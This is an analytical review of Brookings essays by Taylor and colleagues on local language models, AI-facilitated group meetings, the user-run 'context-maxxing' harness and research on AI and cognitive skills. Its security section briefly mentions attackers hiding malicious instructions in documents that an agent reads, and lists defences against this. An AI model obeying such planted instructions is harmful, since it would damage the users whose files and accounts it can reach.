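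The essay also leaves more basic questions open. Few towns have enough text to train a language model from scratch, so most would have to adapt an existing one and would inherit whatever biases it contains. Taylor and colleagues don't say which model that would be, how good a LocalM must be before people prefer it to a commercial chatbot, or what happens to residents' data when they move away. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralized political economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of big ones. The case for LocalMs depends on the same condition, which the essay assumes.

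### Big bets

The third principle is to concentrate on a few large applications that could show why this kind of AI matters. One is a regional or global platform for trading green energy, on which LocalMs would check and exchange data about the carbon emissions behind each unit of power. This is the most concrete example, but it's unclear why it needs language models, since meters supply most of the data. Sellers also have an incentive to make their power look clean, so a model controlled by their own community is poorly suited to checking their data.

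Taylor and colleagues also cite Interspecies Money, a prototype that uses AI to represent the interests of non-human life. The AI's loyalty is especially hard to check in this case because an animal can't object when the AI gets its interests wrong.

They suggest supplying the computing power, data and talent through an "Airbus for AI", a public–private consortium of national AI labs from middle-sized powers that would offer the results as public utilities. That might well be worth doing, but it is very different from a town having its own small model. It also resembles the expensive national infrastructure they criticize at the start of the essay, except that several countries would share the cost.

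### What meetings and simulations miss

In *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (December 2025), Taylor and Scott Page describe two camps of experts who work on the same policy problems but rarely together.

One camp organizes meetings. Its methods include the RAND Corporation's Delphi technique for drawing out expert judgment and, more recently, 17 Rooms. In a good meeting, people establish what everyone knows, can set aside their institution's talking points, and leave with commitments about who will do what by when. But only a limited number of people can take part, usually for a few hours or at most a couple of days. They may agree on a decent plan without seeing that it conflicts with someone else's.

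The other camp builds simulations. A typical model tracks quantities such as forest area and the flows that change them, so it can show how deforestation affects biodiversity, land use and livelihoods. No group of people could keep all those connections in mind. But Taylor and Page note that simulations tend to rely on old or patchy data and rarely include the local negotiations that determine whether a policy happens.

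Their example is a government considering ideas for a faster transition to green energy. A meeting would produce a story about the likely effects, the risks and the people whose support is needed. A simulation might produce a range of probable emissions for each community. Policymakers can't average a story and a probability distribution. Taylor and Page hope that language models can translate between them, in what they call a "room+model" process:

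1. Residents, practitioners and modellers draw up a shared map of the energy system.
2. They meet to discuss options. AI teammates transcribe the discussion and record the arguments, the assumptions, who said what, the evidence and the level of agreement.
3. Between meetings, this record updates the map and the simulation.
4. The organizers bring selected results back to the next meeting as charts, prompts and "what if" questions.
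5. The group reconsiders its plan, and the cycle starts again.

If an engineer mentioned that wind farms in her district wait four years for a grid connection, but the simulation used a figure of two, the AI would flag the difference. The modellers would then change the figure, and participants at the next meeting would see how much later emissions fall. This could save a lot of work. Taylor and Page describe earlier attempts to involve participants in modelling as effective but cumbersome.

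Many remarks are harder to convert. If a mayor says that her town "won't stand for" new pylons, the software has to turn that into a delay or a probability, or leave it out, and a made-up number looks as reliable in a simulation as a measured one. People will also choose their words differently once they know that their remarks change the forecast. For example, a mayor who opposes the pylons has a reason to predict a long delay.

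### The entropy of thought

Taylor and Page also suggest that AI could track the "entropy of thought" during a meeting and step in if the group is agreeing too quickly or too slowly. They give no formula, but one possible measure is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the options, where p is the share of people who favour each option. The table illustrates this with eight people and four options.

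| Number favouring each option | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 4 × (0.25 × 2) | 2 bits |
| 6-1-1-0 | (0.75 × 0.415) + 2 × (0.125 × 3) | about 1.06 bits |
| 8-0-0-0 | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |

If a group fell from 2 bits to 0 in the first three minutes, the AI might ask someone to argue for another option. But the score doesn't measure whether the group is right, so eight people who agree on a bad plan score the same as eight who agree on a good one. It also doesn't measure people's reasons. Six people might favour a wind farm for incompatible reasons, and their agreement could end as soon as they discuss where to build it.

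### Experiments with AI in the discussion

Taylor and Page propose four questions for research:

- When does AI in the room help people to understand a problem and reason about it, and when does it distract, bias or intimidate them?
- How can the record of a discussion update a simulation, so that the simulation reflects what people are really trying?
- What infrastructure and rules would make people willing to contribute their words?
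- What kind of culture allows such a process to work well, with both curiosity and scepticism?

Recent experiments bear mainly on the first. The art heist study behind Taylor's 2024 essay only simulated AI messages. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) sent actual AI messages to real groups, with encouraging results. They gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden profile task, in which each group had to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member held two private facts about each candidate, and the right choice depended on those facts.

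After new messages, GPT-5 scored how useful it would likely be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the system sent the corresponding message. The AI had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer.

| Condition | Groups that chose correctly | Private facts shared about the best candidate, out of six |
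|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| AI messages each member privately | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| AI messages the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

This is the best evidence so far that something like an AI teammate can help a group, and the experiment needed neither digital twins nor wearable microphones. It is less clear why the groups with AI did better. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were more than four times as high in groups with AI. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout.

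Results were less favourable in an earlier and larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025), in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. AI facilitation led people to share more information, but neither AI nor human facilitation significantly improved their decisions. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the design of the interventions may explain why their own result differed, but nobody has yet repeated it.

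The Google DeepMind study *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to Taylor and Page's plans because its task had no right answer, as is usual in policy meetings. In groups of three, 879 people decided how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because groups agreed so well without them. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but speaking turns were about as unequal as without one.

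The facilitators also changed where the money went. In the second study, one charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less when a facilitator prompted the group with questions, and 3.8 points less when it summarized the discussion. Parisi and colleagues think the AI made people's unusual proposals seem more reasonable by repeating them. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the discussions lasted only five minutes. Still, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI shifted the outcome.

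In a room+model process, such a bias could spread from the meeting to the simulation. A facilitator that gives undue weight to one proposal would also write the record used to update the simulation, and the results would then look like independent support at the next meeting. Organizers could guard against this by having participants correct the record before it reaches the modellers, and by comparing the results with those based on another model's summary of the transcript.

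### Recorded talk

Taylor and Page worry that some AI tools could "quietly hollow out" the relationships and institutions that people need in order to solve problems together. Córdova and colleagues similarly worry that groups might lose the ability to organize themselves. One of their participants wrote that the AI "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did". A team whose members all felt this way would have a problem. A single short session can't show whether such effects build up over months.

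The more immediate danger is monitoring, because an employer or a ministry could use a record of who said what, and how far each person agreed, to find dissenters or opponents. Monitoring could also spoil the meeting. Taylor and Page credit good meetings with getting people past their institution's talking points, but an official who knows that software is logging every remark has good reason to stick to them.

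They want people to be confident that the tools will represent their interests and won't be used to control them. The safeguards they mention are digital identities, data-sharing rules, evaluations, governance and explicit limits on what the AI may do, but the essay doesn't give details. Kehler and colleagues are more specific. Their system hides names during the discussion and keeps an audit trail of how it reached its conclusions. But it also records who the contributors are and ranks them by the relevance of the knowledge they supplied, and a manager might ask to see that ranking.

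Modellers need to know where a claim came from, but participants may need to be sure that nobody can trace it to them. As a compromise, the convenor could keep the speaker's name and pass on only the claim and the speaker's type of expertise, though this would still identify the only grid engineer in a small town. People would also need the right to have a remark deleted, and the organizers would have to specify who can read the transcripts and when they will delete them.

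### From the planned demonstration to data centres

Taylor and Page suggest linking a 17 Rooms-style process on food or climate to an existing simulation as a first demonstration. One candidate is POLYTRoPos, a European Commission initiative that models innovation and change in particular places. Its contributors have asked for more participation. The organizers would ask whether people saw trade-offs earlier, agreed faster, and felt better informed and more connected.

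The charity experiment shows that people can feel better served by a process that has not improved, so those measures are not enough. Taylor and Page prefer a series of adaptive trials to one large experiment, which is reasonable while the method is still changing. But at least some trials should include similar groups that work without AI and check later whether anyone carried out the plans.

A 17 Rooms working group has since taken up a more contentious subject. Brookings' *Could AI help communities navigate the data center boom?* (2026) asks whether AI could help communities that host data centres reach better shared decisions. Its summary mentions no trial. Taylor appears to be the lead author. A publication list on Brookings' page for a September 2026 event, *Can communities mitigate their rising concerns about data centers?*, includes a piece dated September 30 with 15 authors, starting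 with Taylor, Page and Krishna.

Data centres would be a demanding test. According to the event page, communities that resist them cite opaque land-use agreements, higher electricity bills, and environmental and workforce concerns. AI could help residents understand an agreement or estimate their future bills, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether the tax revenue is worth the noise and power lines.

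## User control over context, and how the essays were received, 2026

Vibe teaming and the room+model process both depend on recording what people say and giving it to an AI system. In *Context-maxxing*, Taylor and Krishna (2026) ask who should control that information. Their Brookings working paper is dated April 2026 and came out on May 6.

Taylor and Krishna start from the fact that a language model retains nothing between requests. When a chatbot seems to remember a user's job, software has stored that detail and sent it to the model with the new question. They use "context" to mean the information a user supplies, such as instructions, documents and past exchanges. A harness is the software that stores this context, selects what to send to the model and connects the model to tools. ChatGPT and Claude.ai come with harnesses that their makers run.

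Taylor and Krishna conclude that a model's usefulness depends heavily on context, and that whoever runs the harness controls the context. Suppose two officials ask the same model to criticize a housing plan. One types only the question. The other's harness adds the city's budget, notes from three meetings and the mayor's earlier objections, so she will probably get a more useful answer.

AI companies have an incentive to keep control of users' context because it helps them improve their products. According to the working paper, about 94% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users were on the free tier in early 2026, and OpenAI could train on their conversations unless they changed a setting. Business customers' contracts usually exempt them from such training.

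Taylor and Krishna use "context-maxxing" to mean keeping as much control as possible over one's context by running the harness oneself. The term plays on "token-maxxing", the practice of pushing employees to use as much AI as they can. Their main example is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that spread rapidly in January 2026.

### Cognitive agency

The goal is "cognitive agency", which Taylor and Krishna define as the capacity to think and act with AI in ways that support three things:

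- **Control** is the ability to shape the information environment, including what the system stores, who can see it and whether users can take it elsewhere.
- **Efficacy** is the ability to pursue goals effectively with AI. For groups, this also requires varied perspectives, social perceptiveness and a shared understanding of goals.
- **Mastery** is lasting capability that grows through use. For groups, it includes passing knowledge on to newcomers.

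A person can have control, efficacy or mastery without the others. An analyst might own all her files and produce excellent memos with AI while slowly losing the ability to write one herself. Taylor and Krishna expect control to bring efficacy and mastery, which is the claim in their argument that most needs evidence. They also count portable files and templates towards mastery, but having good templates doesn't show that a person has learned anything.

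### How a policy team would use it

Taylor and Krishna each built a version of the system at Brookings. It has five building blocks.

| Building block | Purpose | At Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Keeps instructions and memory in readable files and selects what the model sees | OpenClaw, which they reach through Slack and Telegram |
| Model access | Connects the harness to several providers, who charge by the amount of text processed | Models from Anthropic and Google, and the open model Apertus |
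| Context web | Gives the harness notes, messages, documents and transcripts to draw on | Roam Research, Slack, Airtable, Google Drive and Otter.ai |
| Security | Limits who can reach the harness and what it can do | Private network, firewall, restricted permissions |
| Hosting | Keeps the system running | A Mac mini and a rented cloud server |

Using it well takes three skills, which Taylor and Krishna call specification, orchestration and exploration. Suppose a 17 Rooms group wants to get drought payments to farmers faster. With the templates and agents from the Brookings system, the work might go like this:

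1. **Specification** means writing down expertise in a form that people and models can reuse. The team files its meeting transcripts and notes, and organizes them with a template of five questions. These cover the specific problem, the proposed solution, how it would work, who must do what by when, and what remains uncertain.
2. **Orchestration** means directing the work among people and AI agents. A coordinating agent passes the relevant notes to a research agent, which drafts answers to the five questions. Another agent criticizes the draft for policy detail, political feasibility, implementation and communication. The team reviews the result, and a drafting agent turns it into a briefing or a memo.
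3. **Exploration** means putting the time saved into new work. The team might interview farmers and payment officials, then add what it learns to the files.

The work is split up because models tend to do worse when given too much text. Taylor and Krishna report that some practitioners fill only 40–60% of a model's usable capacity. They prefer a single coordinator because an early mistake can spread when agents work independently and nobody checks them.

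Taylor and Krishna used the same four headings for criticism in April 2025, when they questioned ChatGPT about its poverty strategy. In the newer system, an agent does much of the questioning. This saves time, but it also leaves to the agent some of the critical thinking that the method is supposed to protect.

The working paper reports "notable control, efficiency, and mastery gains" from using the system on several projects, but gives no measurements. It promises a further paper with findings. Brookings' *Context-maxxing* (2026), the web page that introduces the working paper, thanks three people for evaluation work but reports no results from it.

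### Evidence that people lose skills

The case against ordinary chatbots rests on experiments in which people did worse, or seemed to think less, after relying on AI. The best known is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Gerlich (2025) recounts in *From Offloading to Engagement* that the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt less ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

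Someone who lets a machine write will show less mental effort during the task, so the brain recordings don't establish a loss of ability. A fourth session, in which people swapped conditions, is more relevant. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, those who began without AI and then received ChatGPT outperformed those who had used it throughout. This suggests an advantage in thinking first and using AI later, but only 18 people took part in the session.

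*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers recruited 1,222 people for three randomized experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had already been given the problems and, for the fractions, the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

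| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach that threshold by copying answers. The control group therefore lost more of its weaker members. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap in correct answers fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

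How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. All three sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so they cannot show whether the harm lasts or builds up.

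### Evidence that structure helps

Taylor and Krishna's main evidence on the other side is an experiment by Gerlich, who asked 150 people in Germany, Switzerland and the UK to write about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy. Each person wrote once alone, once with ChatGPT and no instructions, and once with ChatGPT under a five-step procedure. In the procedure, people first worked out their own position, then used ChatGPT only to look up facts. Next they wrote an argument, asked ChatGPT to point out gaps and counterarguments, and revised.

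Three experts scored the answers out of 30 without knowing which condition each came from. People averaged 18.35 alone, about 20.9 with unguided ChatGPT and 26.15 with guidance. According to the abstract, unguided use did not improve reasoning, but the reported gain of 2.56 points over working alone was statistically significant.

The large gain from guidance is hard to interpret. Gerlich says he varied the order of the three tasks, but also that everyone worked alone first and with guidance last. If the second description is right, people had answered the same question twice before they received guidance. The procedure also included an instruction to look for counterarguments, which the scoring specifically rewarded.

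Taylor and Krishna write that structured prompting "reverses" the pattern of cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. The experiment gives weak support for this. Participants filled in the offloading questionnaire only once, after all three tasks, so their average scores cannot show how much they offloaded in each. They also took no later test without AI. The study shows that people can write better answers with a good procedure, but not whether their thinking improves.

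*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), a small pilot, gives some reason for caution. It tested an AI tool that asked students questions instead of simply answering theirs. The 14 students in a research methods course improved on material tied to the course but not on a standardized test of critical thinking, though the class was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

### Control over what?

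None of these experiments tested context-maxxing. They varied whether people had AI or how they used it, but everyone who had AI worked through an ordinary chat interface or similar software. Taylor and Krishna acknowledge this limitation and call for studies that give the same tasks to people using different kinds of AI software, and for studies that follow users' skills over time. Yet they also write that current evidence associates proprietary systems with "cognitive erosion". Because the experiments had no comparison group that ran its own software, they can't show whether ownership of the software contributed to any such erosion.

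"Control" has two meanings in the argument. In the experiments, it means thinking deliberately instead of asking for a finished answer. In context-maxxing, it means running the software and owning the files. A person can easily have one without the other. For example, someone who runs her own harness can still ask it to write the whole memo, and a student with a free ChatGPT account can ask only for hints.

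Gerlich's guided participants had less freedom than the unguided ones, because facilitators watched their screens and intervened if a participant asked ChatGPT to produce an argument. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and others, in which high-school students did worse on their own after practising mathematics with GPT-4. A version of the AI designed to support learning reduced the harm. Both results suggest that well-chosen restrictions protect people's skills, and in both cases someone other than the user chose them.

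A harness could help people impose such limits on themselves. A team could write a standing instruction for the model to ask for the team's view before offering its own. But Taylor and Krishna note in their own comparison that users of commercial chatbots can also set instructions and organize project folders. Other researchers looking at the same evidence emphasize habits of use. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that what matters appears to be how people organize their reliance on AI and their checking of its output.

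Liu and colleagues instead think AI developers should build systems that support users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate requests. They expect user-facing fixes to help only "at the margins". Running one's own harness doesn't change how a company trained the model inside it.

### Errors in the references

Taylor and Krishna used context-maxxing to produce the working paper itself. They used AI models in OpenClaw to help synthesize their analysis and draft the text, which they then revised and checked. They also thank a fact-checker.

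Two of its references nevertheless name the wrong authors, though the titles and journals are correct. The paper credits Gerlich's experiment to Fetterman, Wilkerson and Blankenship, and Doshi and Hauser's study of AI-assisted stories to four other people. Language models often make this kind of mistake, but the paper doesn't indicate how these arose. It also cites a 2021 study of cognitive offloading as evidence about AI tools like ChatGPT, although ChatGPT did not yet exist.

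These errors don't change what the studies found. But Taylor and Krishna argue that people can verify AI output more reliably when they own and can inspect the process that produced it. Readable files let users see what information the model received, but they still have to look up a reference to check whether it is right.

### Security, cost and privacy

Users who run a harness are responsible for its security. An agent that can read files and send email can do a lot of damage if an attacker takes over the harness, steals its passwords or hides malicious instructions in a document. Taylor and Krishna report that researchers found many poorly secured OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. They recommend separating the harness from other systems, giving it as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping an off switch.

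They also suggest that managing these risks gives people a more accountable relationship with their technology. This may be true for a specialist, but a small charity could be left with nobody competent in charge of security. In the Brookings interview *How to use generative AI without losing your mind*, Krishna acknowledges that people can hold a commercial vendor accountable for a data breach and calls this "a real trade-off".

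Cost is a smaller obstacle for most organizations. Taylor and Krishna estimate that dedicated hardware costs about $600 to $2,000, while a cloud server costs $10 to $40 a month. Each of their own installations took 20–25 hours to set up, with roughly $600 in model fees during that period. They see some benefit in paying by use, because it encourages people to choose context carefully. It could also discourage people from asking for a second opinion or checking an answer with another model.

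Privacy improves less than the word "control" might suggest. Unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, the harness still sends selected context to the model's provider. Taylor and Krishna concede this in a footnote, but argue that users can decide more deliberately what to send, to whom and on what terms. That is a real gain, though a team that uses several providers may spread its information among more companies. Since contracts already exclude many business customers' data from training, an organization could get part of the benefit by changing its subscription.

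Users' independence from vendors also has limits. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their Claude plans with third-party agents such as OpenClaw. Users with portable files can't make a company keep its old terms, but they can switch to another model, which supports Taylor and Krishna's case for portability.

### Who would benefit?

When Ren asked whether context-maxxing would help skilled users pull further ahead, Taylor agreed that the practice takes time, resources and technical ability. He compared today's users to Formula 1 teams, whose technology might later improve ordinary cars, and said public subsidies and common standards would speed this up. He advised beginners to ask an AI for help and try a tool such as Claude Code or Codex. But both are commercial products, and the working paper classes Claude Code as a closed system.

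In Gerlich's experiment, participants aged 14 to 18 improved from 13.50 points alone to 20.41 with guidance, a larger relative gain than the overall average. Teaching young people a five-step procedure would be cheaper than helping them install a server and, if this result holds up, could do more to narrow the gap.

### Portable context

Taylor and Krishna want governments to support user-controlled AI much as they might support other digital infrastructure, by making it simpler and cheaper. They cite India's subsidized computing and shared datasets, and local policies in Shenzhen and Wuxi that offer up to 5 million yuan in computing subsidies for projects based on OpenClaw. They also want public funding for shared models and standards, especially in poorer countries.

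The Model Context Protocol is a standard way for AI applications to connect to files, databases and other tools, and several large AI companies have adopted it. The proposed Human Context Protocol would build on it by standardizing how people carry their context from one AI service to another.

Suppose an analyst has taught a chatbot that she writes for finance ministers, wants short memos and distrusts a certain dataset. She can copy her documents to a rival service, but it may not be able to read the memories and settings the first company stored. With a common format, she could transfer those too and, ideally, choose which parts the new service can access.

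Taylor also wants such standards to give people credit for the context they create, which will be much harder. If fifty employees correct an AI system over a year, a file format can record who made each correction but not how much it was worth. The analyst's files may also contain her colleagues' remarks and her employer's confidential plans. A right to take her context to a new job would need rules about which of these she may keep.

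In the interview, Taylor proposes, alongside portability and credit, that companies disclose what they invest in helping their workers adapt and that governments reward firms that use AI to extend human expertise. Portability is the easiest to justify on present evidence, because it would help people change suppliers even if running a harness had no effect on their thinking. Large subsidies for harnesses would need better evidence of a benefit.

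### Reception

Most of the response to Taylor's essays has come from people who worked with him. Three of the five reviewers named in the 2026 working paper have close ties to the research. Homi Kharas co-wrote the poverty strategy, Scott Page co-wrote the December 2025 essay, and Christoph Riedl co-wrote the art heist study. Their expertise is relevant, and a think tank may reasonably ask them for comments, but their review is not independent.

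Brookings has also done much of the publicity. Junjie Ren, whom Brookings credits with production and communications support for the working paper, conducted both the 2025 interview about vibe teaming and the 2026 interview about context-maxxing. She asked some good critical questions, including one about inequality, but the interviews are part of Brookings' own presentation of the work. The Rockefeller Foundation, Brookings' partner in 17 Rooms, helped fund the paper.

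Taylor has reported interest from carmakers and governments, which could lead to useful trials but doesn't show that an organization has adopted his methods or benefited from them. The clearest outside endorsement is the 2022 journal editorial that welcomed his simulation with Kaufmann and Gupta. That editorial was about the mathematical model and appeared two years before the first of these essays.

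Independent criticism of the essays is hard to find, though the working paper cites sceptics of the technology it recommends. Some early users doubted that OpenClaw was worth the effort of setting up, and Chinese commentators warned that its popularity there might owe as much to hype and job anxiety as to real productivity gains. These objections concern OpenClaw and leave Taylor and Krishna's central claim about cognitive agency largely unexamined.
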